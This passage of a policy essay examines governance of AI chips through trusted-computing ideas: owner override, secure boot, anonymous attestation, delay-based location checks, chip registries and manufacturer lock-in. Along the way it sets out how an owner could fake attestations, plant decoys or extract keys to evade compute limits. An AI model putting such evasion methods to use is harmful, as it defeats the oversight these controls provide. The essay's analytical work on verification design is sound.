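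The rule looks easier to apply to AI chips. A limit of 10^26 operations is much more precise than "security", and only a few bodies would receive the reports. A law could let them use the reports to check the limit and forbid them from passing commercial information to the owner's rivals. It would restrain a domestic regulator but would be harder to enforce against a foreign government.

Kursawe and Stüble's version of the override is another compromise. When the TPM sends false values, it also sends the true ones, encrypted so that only the TPM's manufacturer can read them. The bank cannot tell which program the customer is using and has to serve her. If she later sues over a lost payment, the manufacturer or the court can decrypt the true values and find out whether she used the bank's software.

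In *Owner Override III*, Bechtold compared this to the difference between a property rule and a liability rule. A property rule lets the bank refuse access until it is satisfied, while a liability rule makes it grant access and leaves the two sides to settle afterwards who pays for any damage. He doubted that settling afterwards would be enough for a company that needs to know about the software before it provides anything.

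The same doubt applies to the AI chip. A court that opened the true record a year later could fine a company for an unlicensed training run, and the threat of a fine might deter a company with assets to lose. But the court could not undo what the model had done in the meantime or recover copies that had left the company. The scheme also makes the manufacturer a new key-holder, because its decryption key opens the only true record.

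### Overrides that others can see

Schoen's override conceals the owner's change, but a machine can also let its owner change the software and report the change truthfully. Kursawe and Stüble describe an early example in the same paper, in which an owner could replace the master key for sealed storage with one she knows, so she can always open her own data. The start-up code would record the replacement in its measurements, and a company could then decide whether to send her anything. They would not let her obtain a master key that had already protected other people's content.

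Both principles later reached ordinary products. On PCs, secure boot is part of UEFI, the standard for the firmware that starts the operating system. According to Microsoft, the PC's maker usually creates a "platform key", which controls a list of further keys, and the holders of those keys can change the lists of approved and forbidden software. Microsoft requires one of these further keys to be its own, so that it can approve new operating systems and ban harmful ones.

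Microsoft's rules for Windows 8 caused controversy over how much control owners should have. *Windows 8 'Secure Boot' Issue Could Apply Only to ARM Hardware* (Mackie, 2012) quotes the rules. On ordinary PCs, a physically present user had to be able to switch off secure boot without the platform key, and no program could do it for her. On devices with ARM processors, which at the time were mostly tablets, manufacturers had to make switching it off impossible. They also had to block "custom mode", in which users approve software with their own signatures. Mackie reports one possible explanation from the Software Freedom Law Center, which is that locking PCs would have angered people who wanted to install an older Windows, while no older Windows existed for ARM devices. If that is right, PC owners kept their power for commercial reasons that had little to do with security.

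Later rules are less strict on manufacturers. Microsoft's *UEFI requirements for Windows editions on SoC platforms*, which covers compact devices with most functions on one chip, lets the manufacturer decide whether to offer an off-switch or a custom mode. In custom mode, owners can install their own platform key and choose which signatures the machine accepts. A 2020 post from Fedora, a Linux project, quotes similar wording for "locked down" platforms, which its author took to mean only ARM devices.

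Two of Microsoft's requirements matter for AI chips. First, the device must record the fingerprint of the platform key in its measurements, so an outsider who receives an attestation can tell the owner's key from the manufacturer's. Second, even a physically present user may not make an exception for a program that has failed its signature check, although an owner in custom mode can change the rules.

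There are good reasons for that second restriction. In slides for a 2013 industry event, Microsoft warned that the person at the keyboard may be a thief, or an "evil maid" who installs hidden software on an unattended laptop, and recommended a password to guard against this (UEFI Forum, 2013). It also noted that users want to get on with their work and tend to click "Yes" on a question they do not understand, which helps criminals install ransomware.

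Large organisations can manage their own keys more carefully. NSA's *UEFI Secure Boot Customization* (2020) advises them to customise secure boot instead of switching it off when it conflicts with their software, even if they then have to sign some start-up programs themselves. NSA's later *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) says that customised secure boot can be hard to configure and maintain. So owner-held keys are an established practice that a government security agency recommends, at least where the owner wants to protect its own machines.

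Phones offer the clearest example of a visible override. The Android Open Source Project's *Device state* explains that a locked phone starts only properly signed software, while an unlocked one starts any software after showing a warning. Unlocking deletes the user's data so that a thief cannot read it by unlocking the phone. On some models, including Google's Pixel phones, the owner can also install her own key and relock the phone, which then checks software against that key.

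According to the Android Open Source Project's *Boot flow*, an Android phone shows a yellow warning at every start if it uses the owner's key and an orange one if it is unlocked. It also passes the colour to the operating system. The project's *Device Integrity* requires manufacturers to make phones report correctly whether they are unlocked. An employer who manages staff phones can also see the colour, and Google's *VerifiedBootState* defines orange as meaning that anyone may have modified the device.

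This would not have satisfied Schoen, because a visible override does not protect the owner from other people's reactions. The owner of an unlocked phone can run what she likes, but her bank or employer can see that it is unlocked and turn her away, which is what owner override was meant to prevent.

Doctorow (2012) distinguished "lockdown" from "certainty" in his talk *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing*. Under lockdown, a machine comes with a fixed list of trusted signers and starts only software they have signed. Under certainty, the owner chooses the signers and the machine accurately reports what is about to run. He classed the iPhone as lockdown and thought Android offered freedom without certainty, because it did not check the software before starting. A Pixel phone with the owner's key now comes close to the certainty he wanted.

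Certainty in this sense covers only what the owner knows about her own machine. For limits on AI, the main question is whether a third party should know it as well.

### Both overrides on the 10^26 chip

Suppose the owner of 100,000 AI chips wants to train a model with 10^27 operations, ten times the limit, without permission. The chips would normally block the training run.

A false report alone does not lift the limit if the chips accept only the manufacturer's firmware, because they keep counting. But it can help the owner evade the limit if enforcement depends on reports. If the issuer renews a licence after seeing evidence of the training code, the owner could run a forbidden program, attest to a harmless one and receive the next licence. If he can also load his own firmware, he can remove the counter and attest to the original version, so outsiders still receive reports that the limit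 is in place. For anyone who relies on those reports, this is worse than having no attestation.

An override that the owner can use secretly defeats any limit meant to constrain the owner. Limits that the owner wants, such as protection against hackers or a kill switch for an escaping model, would still work.

With a visible override, the owner can load the same firmware, but the chips report that he has. Schoen wanted the owner to control both what the chips run and what they report. A visible override gives the owner only the first power, because the key that signs the reports stays in a part of the chip that his firmware cannot reach. He could still block the reports, so outsiders would have to expect them at regular intervals and treat a missing report as a sign that the limit is off.

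The others gain time to react, and how much depends on when the owner unlocks the chips. A cluster of this size needs about 12 days to reach the 10^26 threshold. If he unlocks it at the start, they have those 12 days. But he could wait to unlock it until the run is just below the threshold, which would give them no time before he crossed it. They would still have about 104 days before he reached 10^27.

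One possible remedy is to copy Android's rule that unlocking deletes the user's data. The chips could encrypt the half-trained model so that only the approved firmware can read it, and destroy the key whenever somebody unlocks them. The owner would then have to restart training from zero, so the others would always have at least 12 days. This works only if the chips have never let an unencrypted copy out, so it needs something like flexHEG's sealed enclosure.

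This arrangement gives others the chance to respond to the run, for example by stopping further sales or sending inspectors, but it does not prevent the run. The prospect of a response may be enough to deter a company subject to domestic law. It is less likely to deter a state that has already decided to accept the consequences, and the response itself is less likely to help if the harm comes first.

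### From one person's PC to a cluster

Schoen's argument was more limited than later accounts suggest. TCG's members had told him that companies sometimes want to let others enforce rules on their machines. If two companies share trade secrets under a contract, each wants to know that the other's computers will protect the documents, and owner override would let either company secretly break its promise. In his 2004 comments, Schoen looked for a way to allow this kind of enforcement between companies without exposing the public to the same demands.

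He suggested a TPM whose reports only specified, registered parties could verify, after a deliberate arrangement outside the computer. He also suggested making each report slow to check, so that a company could verify a few business partners but not millions of customers. He had not worked out the first idea in detail, and he was sceptical about how much demand there was. Still, both ideas fit large AI clusters fairly well, because there are few owners to check and a treaty or licence could name the parties allowed to check them. Two AI companies that each accept a limit only if the other does are in much the same position as his two companies with a contract.

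The case for owner control also assumes that an owner's choices mainly affect the owner. Schoen argued that the person asked to buy a trusted computer should have the final say over its security rules. This is persuasive for disputes about browsers or music files. But if a training run could produce a system that endangers people unconnected to the buyer, having paid for the chips is not enough to justify giving the buyer the final say.

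Doctorow took harm to others seriously and reached different conclusions for different machines. He opposed letting only governments sign the firmware for self-driving cars. He argued that determined attackers would break the lock and that cars have to cope with badly behaved traffic anyway. He found aircraft and nuclear reactors "much trickier." He still disliked the precedent of letting authorities control software, but thought it might not spread, because both industries already accept surprise inspections that nobody would tolerate elsewhere.

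Large AI clusters are more like nuclear reactors than cars in some ways. They are few, expensive and hard to hide, and inspectors could visit them. But no country inspects them as closely as it inspects reactors, and their dangers are less well understood. The comparison therefore supports an outside key-holder only if the cluster's owner also gets the protections that come with heavy regulation, such as published rules and a right of appeal.

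The case for an override also depends on whether the owner is a person or a company. Doctorow defended owner control on the grounds of property rights and human rights. A company has property rights, but a limit on its computing cluster does not threaten hearing or private conversations, his examples of what a person has at stake. His practical argument applies better to companies. People close to a problem know things that a distant designer cannot foresee, so someone on the spot should be able to overrule the machine. A hospital might need to do this if a computation it needs in an emergency is blocked. A quick exemption would meet that need without giving the owner the power to remove the rule.

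Many AI chips have an owner and a separate user because cloud companies rent them out. Attestation lets the customer check, before sending private data, that the chip runs firmware that shields the data from the owner. If an override could conceal what the chip is running, the cloud company could show her a false report. Doctorow noticed a similar conflict between owners and users and proposed a user override. Someone using a computer in an internet café could make it suspend and encrypt the owner's system, start her own, and erase her files when she leaves. The start-up software would confirm to each of them that the other had not tampered with anything. Doctorow admitted that he had no general solution. Still, it would be strange for a campaign about personal freedom to result in a rule that the owner may always deceive the user.

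The question is harder when the owner is a state. A government that buys foreign chips has a strong reason to want an override, since whoever holds the outside key could shut down computers that its hospitals or army depend on. A government would also be the hardest owner for others to punish. Such a government and its treaty partners may be able to agree on no more than a visible override, which would let the government lift the limits in an emergency but would show its partners that it had done so.

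AI chips also differ from PCs in what an owner loses when they are locked. Schoen valued the PC because all its users could extend what it does. Doctorow argued that nobody can build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the one that worries a regulator. A cap on how many operations a cluster can perform avoids part of this problem, because enforcing it does not require identifying particular programs. The owner also still has ordinary computers for everything else. Doctorow's argument would regain its force if the rules restricted what the chips are used for rather than how much computation they do.

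Doctorow has since become more hostile to the approach. *Demon-haunted computers are back, baby*, a January 2024 issue of his newsletter Pluralistic, describes machines designed to treat their owners as untrusted as a system that "works well, but fails badly". If the owner cannot inspect or override a part of the machine, an attacker who takes over that part can hide there from the owner. He cites malicious software that researchers have found in UEFI firmware, and a newly discovered flaw that could expose computers in data centres. Taking the override away therefore creates a serious risk. A visible override would reduce it, because the owner could at least replace compromised firmware with his own.

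### A model on a home computer

Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters its developer has published, runs it on a graphics card at home, and removes its safeguards with a little further training. Should anyone else hold a key to that card?

The limit of 10^26 operations does not affect an owner with a single card, which could not reach it in her lifetime. If the card were as fast as a data-centre chip, she could further train an existing model with 10^20 operations, a millionth of the limit, in a little over a day. A rule that could stop her would have to be based on the model itself.

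A list of banned models would be easy to evade, because changing a single parameter gives the file a new fingerprint, so the card would have to run only models on an approved list. That would lock down a personal computer, and Schoen's original argument applies to it almost word for word. The rule would stop hobbyists and researchers who alter models for harmless reasons, and large developers would have an interest in keeping their rivals' models off the list. The owner would also be a private person, without a regulator's appeal procedure or staff lawyers.

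A model run on a home computer can still endanger other people. If a small model could give one person the means to kill thousands, owner control would let her bypass any hardware limit on running it. But a lock on every home computer would affect every owner, and one determined person could defeat it for everyone by breaking it and sharing the method. A developer can instead withhold a dangerous model's parameters, which affects far fewer people.

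A limit on data-centre chips can exempt home graphics cards, at least while the most dangerous work needs thousands of processors. A buyer could get around the limit by filling a warehouse with home cards. A rule based on how many cards work together would cover the warehouse and still leave individual owners in control of their own machines.

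## What the chip reports, and to whom

Whoever enforces a limit on how many cards work together needs reports from the chips to count them, but doesn't need a key to the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an arrangement in which owners can run whatever they like on their flexHEG devices, and governments can only ask for proof of what they have run. A government that objects to the answer cannot stop the chips, so it has to respond by other means, such as sanctions.

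Aarne and Petrie think this would add little to governments' ability to abuse their power, partly because information technology already makes surveillance easy. That seems too relaxed, because someone who can only read reports still learns things the owner may want to keep private, and can punish an owner who refuses to send them. Critics of trusted computing raised both problems about PCs.

### One key, many recipients

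Each TPM, the security chip in a PC, contains a unique key that lets outsiders recognise the chip as genuine. If the chip signed every report with that key, a user's bank, her bookshop and a political forum could compare signatures and see that the same machine had visited all three. If the bank knew her name, the others could learn it too. Schoen (2003), in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, compared this with cookies, the small files websites use to recognise returning visitors. A user can delete her cookies to appear as a new visitor, but she cannot replace the key in her TPM.

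The TCPA consortium's first remedy was a trusted intermediary, often called a privacy CA (certificate authority):

1. The TPM creates a new pair of keys for signing reports.
2. It sends the new public key to the intermediary and uses its unique key to prove that it is genuine.
3. The intermediary checks that the unique key is not on a list of stolen keys, then signs a certificate saying only that the new key belongs to a genuine TPM.
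4. The TPM signs its report with the new key and attaches the certificate.

The verifier learns what software is running and that some genuine TPM signed the report. If the TPM uses a different key for each recipient, the recipients cannot match their records. If somebody steals a TPM's unique key, the intermediary stops issuing certificates for it and can warn verifiers about the certificates it has already issued.

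But the intermediary can match every pseudonym to a chip, so a leak of its records or a private deal with a verifier would undo the protection. Schoen added that recipients decide which intermediaries to trust and could accept only those that protect privacy badly.

Direct anonymous attestation (DAA) removes the intermediary from these transactions. *Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) describes a scheme in which an issuer, such as the manufacturer, certifies a secret number inside the TPM once, without seeing it. The TPM can then prove to any verifier that it has a certified secret without revealing the secret or the certificate. Not even the issuer can later find out which TPM produced the proof.

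Each signature also contains a tag:

tag = base^*f* mod *p*

Here *f* is the TPM's secret, *p* is a public prime number, and the base is a number that the verifier and the TPM use for that signature. The proof also covers the tag, so the TPM cannot substitute a false one. With the toy values *p* = 23 and *f* = 7, a base of 2 gives the tag 13, because 2^7 is 128, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. A base of 3 gives the tag 2, because 3^7 is 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 2.

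A bank that always uses base 2 sees the tag 13 every time, so it recognises a returning chip without knowing which chip it is. A bookshop that uses base 3 sees the tag 2. With numbers of realistic length, the two cannot tell that their tags come from the same secret, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. If the TPM uses a fresh random base each time, even the bank cannot link two visits.

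The tag also lets the bank reject signatures made with a stolen key, once the secret is known. If a thief extracts the secret 7 and publishes it, the bank can compute 2^7 mod 23 = 13 and reject every signature with that tag. A thief who kept the secret private could sign from a thousand machines, and with random bases nobody would notice. A verifier that kept the same base for a day could at least see one tag appearing suspiciously often.

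In a talk titled *Direct Anonymous Attestation* (DAA), Chen says users may choose whether a verifier can link their signatures. Schoen, who had seen the consortium's presentation of DAA in 2003, thought the verifiers would choose in practice. A website can insist on a fixed base, and several websites can agree to use the same one. A user who objects has to do without their services. Schoen credited DAA with making such arrangements visible. The consortium also recognised the problem in its slides, which said a user could avoid verifiers that shared a base and then added "Yes, but..."

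### Whether anyone can really refuse

Intel promised in a draft policy that LaGrande, its own trusted computing project, would be opt-in. Schoen responded with the economist Thomas Schelling's analogy of the secret ballot, in which voters cannot prove how they voted, so nobody gains by threatening or bribing them. Attestation takes a similar protection away from PC owners. Because other people opted in, an owner who never does may lose services she used to have.

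In its principles, the consortium condemned the use of "coercion" to make people use the TPM, but allowed it where a company needed it to remain in business. Schoen pointed out in his 2004 comments that most companies describe all their important decisions as necessary to remain in business. He also showed how a company could exclude people without meaning to. Deciding whether an unfamiliar system is secure might cost millions of dollars, so a company would examine the most common systems first and might never get to the others.

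Suppose an AI company would rather not attest to anything, but a hospital will send it patient records only if its chips prove that they hide the data from the company. The company can turn the hospital away and serve other customers, and the hospital asks only how its own data is treated. This is close to the free exchange that the defenders of trusted computing had in mind.

Insurers are harder to avoid. Suppose four AI companies have expected losses of $1 million, $2 million, $3 million and $4 million a year. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges each $2.5 million, ignoring its own costs and profit. The safest company then uses attestations to prove how it works and pays $1 million. The other three have average expected losses of $3 million, so the insurer raises their premium to that amount, and the company with expected losses of $2 million saves money by reporting too. That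 leaves two companies with an average of $3.5 million, and the safer of them reports as well. The last company pays $4 million whether it reports or not, because the insurer can infer its risk from the fact that it hasn't reported.

Schoen's prediction therefore holds for insurance, but it is less clear that the result is bad. A secret ballot protects a choice the voter is entitled to make alone, whereas a careless AI company can harm other people, and a higher premium gives it a reason to be more careful. The objection is stronger if the insurer asks for more than it needs to price the risk. It is also stronger if the insurer accepts reports only from the best-known chips, because a start-up with safe but unusual hardware would then pay as much as the riskiest company.

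A regulator can make reports a condition of doing business, so it does not need market pressure to get them. Calling such reports voluntary would be misleading. Only legal limits on what the regulator may demand, and on how it may use the answers, can protect the company.

### What an AI chip might disclose

The firmware version is probably the least sensitive item. It tells the reader which rules the chip enforces, but little about the owner's work.

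Operation counts reveal more, since a rival who saw exact monthly figures could estimate when a company's next model would be ready. Petrie and colleagues propose that flexHEG devices produce signed "receipts" for each piece of work and combine them into a less detailed claim. The regulator might then learn only that a model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

Receipts can also help prove that a forbidden run has not happened. A cluster of 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second can do about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 30 days. Suppose the receipts show that 1.5 × 10^26 went into answering customers' questions and 0.6 × 10^26 went unused. That leaves 0.5 × 10^26, which is too little for a forbidden run within the month. The regulator would still need the previous months' receipts, in case the run started earlier, and would have to know about all the company's chips.

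Model properties are the most sensitive item and the hardest to verify. Receipts could contain hashes of the training data, so a developer could later prove to an auditor which files it used. A device could also run an auditor's secret test on a developer's secret model and release only the score. Researchers have already prototyped this on existing hardware. But nobody can yet define "safe" precisely enough for a chip to check it. An auditor might have to read the detailed records under the developer's supervision and leave with only what they could remember. Ansari says that attesting AI workloads well enough for regulators still requires research.

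O'Gara and colleagues worry that leaks could speed up competition between AI developers, who might copy each other's breakthroughs or rush for fear of being copied. They also cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for government agencies to access phone conversations. Concerns about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that, ideally, chips disclose information only with the knowledge and consent of the owner or operator.

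An owner can give meaningful consent only to a message he can read. Schoen described how a spying program could use attestation to set up an encrypted channel to its developer. The owner would know the channel existed but could not read the messages, and the program could stop working if he blocked them. The program could also disguise stolen data as licence renewals and send it a little at a time. AI chips with operating licences would send renewal requests constantly, so this risk deserves more attention than it gets.

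A chip could instead give each signed report in readable form to the chip's owner, who could then encrypt it and send it on. A dishonest manufacturer could still hide secrets inside the attestation certificates, as Schoen warned in his earlier essay on trusted computing. Publishing the designs and testing randomly chosen chips would make that harder.

### Measuring distance with a clock

Of the things a chip could report, its location is closest to practical use. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes doing this with a firmware update and a network of trusted servers near major data-centre hubs.

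A server in a known place sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance = 150 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose the server is in Singapore, more than 2,000 kilometres from mainland China. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, so it cannot be in mainland China. If the reply arrives after 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 kilometres away, so it could be in Shenzhen or near the server on a slow connection.

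A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow one does not prove that it is far. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume the worst whenever a reply fails to rule out a forbidden location. This would catch more smugglers but also penalise honest owners with poor connections. Data centres that stay off the internet for security could not reply at all.

Using several servers can narrow down the area, because the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each. Some methods estimate the actual distance from typical internet speeds, but this makes them easier to fool. Suppose a server's estimate is based on signals covering 100 kilometres per millisecond, to allow for detours and congestion. A chip 1,500 kilometres away on a direct private fibre line, where signals cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, could reply in 15 milliseconds. The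 estimate would put it only 750 kilometres away. The maximum distance based on the speed of light, 2,250 kilometres, would still be correct.

A smuggler could also leave a decoy near the server. Without the chip's private key, the decoy would have to forward each number to the real chip and wait for the answer, and the delay would reveal the decoy. If the smuggler extracted the key, the decoy could answer by itself. The check therefore locates the key, which shows where the chip is only if the key cannot be extracted from it.

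*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the method "relatively low precision". Even a one-millisecond reply places the chip only within a radius of 150 kilometres, which may be too imprecise near a border. The check also doesn't identify who is using the chip, since a customer in Beijing could rent a chip in Singapore over the internet. But the method is cheap. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years.

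The low precision also helps protect privacy. Petrie and colleagues note that a chip could delay its reply so that the timing reveals no more about its location than necessary. In the Singapore example, a reply after 13 milliseconds would put the chip within 1,950 kilometres, which rules out mainland China and reveals little else.

### Refusing a report that the law requires

Aarne and Petrie say that users of flexHEG devices could always know what they are verifying and refuse, for instance if a demand was illegal. But they expect governments to retaliate against those who refuse, since a system based only on reports has no other way to make people comply. Petrie and colleagues say more explicitly that a government could compel an owner to report, though the device itself rarely would.

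Suppose a law requires everyone with more than 10,000 AI chips to report their operation counts, firmware versions and approximate locations each month, and fines those who refuse. The owner has not consented in any ordinary sense. But unlike a Clipper chip user, he will know if officials also demand the hashes of his training data, and he can withhold them while a court decides whether the demand is legal.

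He loses this protection if his operating licence depends on the report. If he refused, his chips would stop, perhaps long before the court heard the case, so whoever had the power to demand the report would also have the power to stop the chips. Location checks carry the same risk. If a chip must confirm its location with a server before it will run, whoever controls the server can shut the chip down by not answering. A law could separate those two powers by punishing refusal only with fines, or by extending the licence during an appeal.

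A chipmaker can require reporting even when no law does. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, writes that Nvidia now requires AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to show where their GPUs are.

### Finding the missing chips

Fines don't work on smugglers, who don't intend to report their chips. To find smuggled chips, an inspector has to be able to tell one chip from another, and anonymous attestation prevents this.

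Suppose a company buys 1,000 chips and secretly sells 600 to smugglers. An inspector asks for a location report from each chip. If the chips use direct anonymous attestation (DAA) with random bases, the company can have the remaining 400 report more than once, and the inspector receives 1,000 valid reports.

If every chip has to use the same base that day, each has a single tag, and the inspector counts only 400 different tags. He then knows that 600 chips are missing, without having identified any of the 400 that reported. The company might borrow 600 chips from a neighbour, but if the neighbour also had to report with that base, the same tags would appear under both names.

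An inspector can use DAA to count chips, even though the chips stay anonymous. But he cannot find out which 600 are missing, refuse to renew their licences, or recognise one of them when it turns up in another country, because DAA was deliberately designed without any way to identify a signer.

Aarne and Petrie therefore want a registry of chips and their owners, preferably with locations. Inspectors could use it to choose chips at random and check them for tampering, and governments could use it to work out who had broken a rule. If a state claimed to have lost chips that it was secretly using, the registry would let the issuer withhold the licences for those chips. Aarne and Petrie think a registry would be unnecessary only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof and could block every violation, and if chips without such devices posed no danger. They consider this very unlikely at first.

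Petrie and colleagues suggest a partial compromise for location checks, in which chips contact the servers anonymously so that nobody can single one out. They concede that the servers could refuse to answer any chip that did not identify itself. Schoen found the same weakness in DAA, where the recipient can also insist on knowing more.

The older remedy may suit AI chips better. An intermediary could give each chip a pseudonym and keep a sealed list matching pseudonyms to serial numbers. The inspector would normally see only the pseudonyms. If 600 chips failed to report, a court could order the intermediary to reveal the serial numbers of those chips and no others.

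Such a list for PCs could have exposed the private lives of millions of people. A serial number in a data centre usually identifies a company, and the reports need not mention its customers. Spies would still value the list, because it could show how many chips an army had bought. Every owner on the list would need to trust whoever kept it. The manufacturer is the obvious candidate, because it put the keys in the chips and knows who bought them.

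## Whether the manufacturer should hold the keys

Chipmakers already sign the firmware for the chips they sell, so unless this arrangement changes, they will also decide which limits those chips enforce. This is practical because the engineers who wrote the firmware can repair it fastest, and nobody has to set up a new signing authority. But a manufacturer can also use the same key to protect its sales.

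### What the owner of an Nvidia chip can change

The owner of a current Nvidia GPU controls most of what happens above the firmware. The owner chooses the operating system, programs and models, and decides when to install updates. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata*, software on the operator's machines also manages the GPU's confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's data while the chip processes it.

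Owners of Nvidia hardware cannot run their own firmware, because only Nvidia can sign it. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that once the firmware has loaded, the hardware prevents anyone from modifying it until the next reset. Owners can't always return to an older version either. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that, for customers using these security features on Hopper systems, the company does not support going back from firmware version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. An owner who installed an update and then found an unwelcome limit in it might have to keep the update.

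A hospital that uses this mode to hide its data from a cloud company has to trust Nvidia instead. Nvidia also runs the services behind attestation. One checks a GPU's evidence, another supplies reference values for genuine firmware, and a third reports whether a certificate is still valid. Using another company's attestation service does not avoid this dependence. According to Intel, its service checks a machine's main processor itself but sends the evidence from Nvidia GPUs to Nvidia. If Nvidia revoked a GPU's certificate, the chip would still run, but customers who insist on attestation would stop sending it work, which would be close to a shutdown for a cloud company that sells confidential computing.

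Nvidia can therefore already change the rules and could sign exemptions, and it has some power to stop chips and read their reports. Other companies have smaller shares of this power. Petrie and Aarne point out that several manufacturers make the components around an AI chip, so a limit in, for example, the network card might need a different company's signature. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention that some makers of ordinary processors restrict a chip to one brand of computer, which limits where its owner can use or resell it.

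### How a lock keeps customers

Ross Anderson thought the main effect of such powers would be on competition. In *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003), he gave the example of a law firm that wants to replace Microsoft Office with OpenOffice, a free rival. In 2003 the firm only had to install the new program, train its staff and convert its files. But if a thousand clients had sent it documents sealed to Microsoft's software, it would need a signed certificate from each client before moving that client's files. In practice the firm would stay with Office, and Microsoft could raise its prices.

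Anderson based this on the economic finding that the value of a software business roughly equals what it would cost all its customers to switch to competitors. A company that already dominates a mature market can grow faster than the market only by making it harder for customers to leave. Printer makers had been doing this since 1996 with chips that let a printer reject other companies' ink cartridges. They had to develop their own hardware, whereas trusted computing would let any software company do the same.

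Schoen feared the same problem on networks, where Microsoft could use attestation to shut out the free file server Samba. The publisher of a server program could also charge rival developers a fee to connect. If a customer tried to leave, the old system might not release her data to the new one. Instant-messaging companies had often tried to shut out rival programs, but the rivals adapted, so the disruption was usually temporary. Attestation could make the exclusion permanent. Without the keys, companies would fail to make compatible products, even though European law allowed them to study a competitor's product for that purpose. Anderson observed that the law gave them a right to try but did not guarantee success.

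### The reply that it is only a tool

David Safford worked at IBM, which was already selling PCs with an early version of the security chip. In *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (Safford, 2002), he answered an earlier edition of Anderson's FAQ by comparing trusted computing to encryption. Governments had wanted to ban encryption because terrorists could use it, and people had recognised that it was a tool with good and bad uses. Safford personally thought copy protection for music and films was "stupid", but he saw no sense in condemning a chip because a bad program could use it, when the same chip kept the owner's private keys safe from viruses.

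He also corrected Anderson on the facts. The chip answered requests and could not control which programs ran. No central authority certified software for it. IBM had never recorded the keys it would need to vouch for its own chips, because no customer had asked it to. An owner could disable or unplug the chip. Anderson's 2003 edition describes the chip as passive, although he attributes the difference to a change in the design.

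Safford was right about the chip that IBM was selling, but his defence depended on properties that a chip enforcing limits on AI can't have. IBM's chip could not block a program, and its designers had not tried to protect it from physical attack by its owner. A chip that limits AI has to block computations, and its owner must not be able to defeat or unplug it. The comparison with encryption also assumes that the user has his own key, whereas in Nvidia's arrangement the manufacturer has it.

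### Twenty years of PCs, phones and consoles

Anderson's predictions were least accurate for the PC, the machine he was writing about. He thought that by 2008 the consequences of switching trusted computing off might be intolerable. Security chips did become standard in PCs, but Microsoft did not use them to seal everybody's documents. Free programs still open Word files, and Samba survived. Apple's music store dropped copy protection from songs in 2009. Anderson also feared that programmers would lose interest in free software once companies could lock up the results, but Linux now runs most of the internet's servers.

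Even so, on most PCs with secure boot, the popular versions of Linux start through a small program that Microsoft has signed with its key. Microsoft has generally been willing to sign it, but its competitors depend on Microsoft continuing to do so.

The critics were much closer to the truth about phones. Schoen had worried that banks would insist on particular software. Many banking apps now use a Google service to check whether an Android phone runs approved software, and some refuse to work if it doesn't, even when the owner has installed an alternative system that is at least as secure. Google engineers proposed a similar check for web browsers in 2023 but dropped it after protests. That December, Apple took only days to block Beeper Mini, an app that let Android phones use Apple's messaging service.

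Games consoles were already locked, and their manufacturers could remove functions after selling them. Sony sold the PlayStation 3 with an option to install Linux and removed it with an update in 2010. Owners who declined the update could no longer play online.

Lock-in seems to have been strongest where one company made the device, signed its software and ran the services people wanted. PCs came from many manufacturers, and their owners could usually install another operating system. Nvidia designs its chips, signs their firmware, supplies much of the software AI developers use and runs the attestation services. In these respects it is more like Apple or Sony than a PC maker, so Anderson's argument is probably stronger for AI chips than it was for PCs.

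### A safety rule that only one supplier can meet

Suppose a government permits training runs above 10^26 operations only on chips with a certified operation counter, and only Nvidia has one. Nobody could then use a rival's chip for those runs, even if it counted just as accurately. Aarne and Petrie warn that manufacturers often integrate security features tightly with the rest of their proprietary systems, which makes it hard for a government to require other companies to copy the features.

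The rule would also let Nvidia charge more. Say a rival offers a developer an equivalent cluster for $80 million, and adapting the developer's software would cost another $5 million. The developer saves money by staying with Nvidia as long as Nvidia charges less than $85 million. Now suppose the developer's models are sealed to Nvidia's firmware, and moving them and getting the new cluster certified would cost another $30 million. Nvidia could then charge almost $115 million for the same chips.

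Open-source software could suffer too. If a licence depends on attested training code, somebody has to compare the code's fingerprint with an approved list. A volunteer who improves an open-source training program changes its fingerprint, so the new version needs approval again. If chips accept only approved models, anyone who adapts an open model needs approval too. Anderson foresaw this problem for a certified version of Linux. Anyone would be free to modify it, but the modified version would lose the certificate. He expected the evaluation to be too expensive for volunteers yet lax enough to pass poor commercial code, and a badly designed AI certificate could have both faults.

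A government can avoid some of this by specifying what a chip must do and letting any manufacturer prove that its chip complies. The rule might say how accurately the chip must count and which attacks it must withstand, with an independent laboratory doing the tests. Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG to work with different types of AI chip. But they say that spreading the security circuits throughout a chip, which makes them harder for an attacker to disable, also makes them harder for auditors to check and for other companies to reuse. As a compromise, they suggest keeping the supervising processor in its own block of the chip and publishing that block's design.

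### Ways to make the manufacturer share

Free-software developers tried to solve the problem with a licence. The General Public License (GPL) covers Linux and many other free programs and lets anyone modify them, but that freedom is of little use on a device that rejects modified versions. So the Free Software Foundation added a clause on "installation information" to version 3, published in 2007. A company that sells a device containing GPLv3 software must give the buyer whatever she needs to install and run a modified version, including any keys. It can do this without revealing its own signing key, for instance by letting her register her own.

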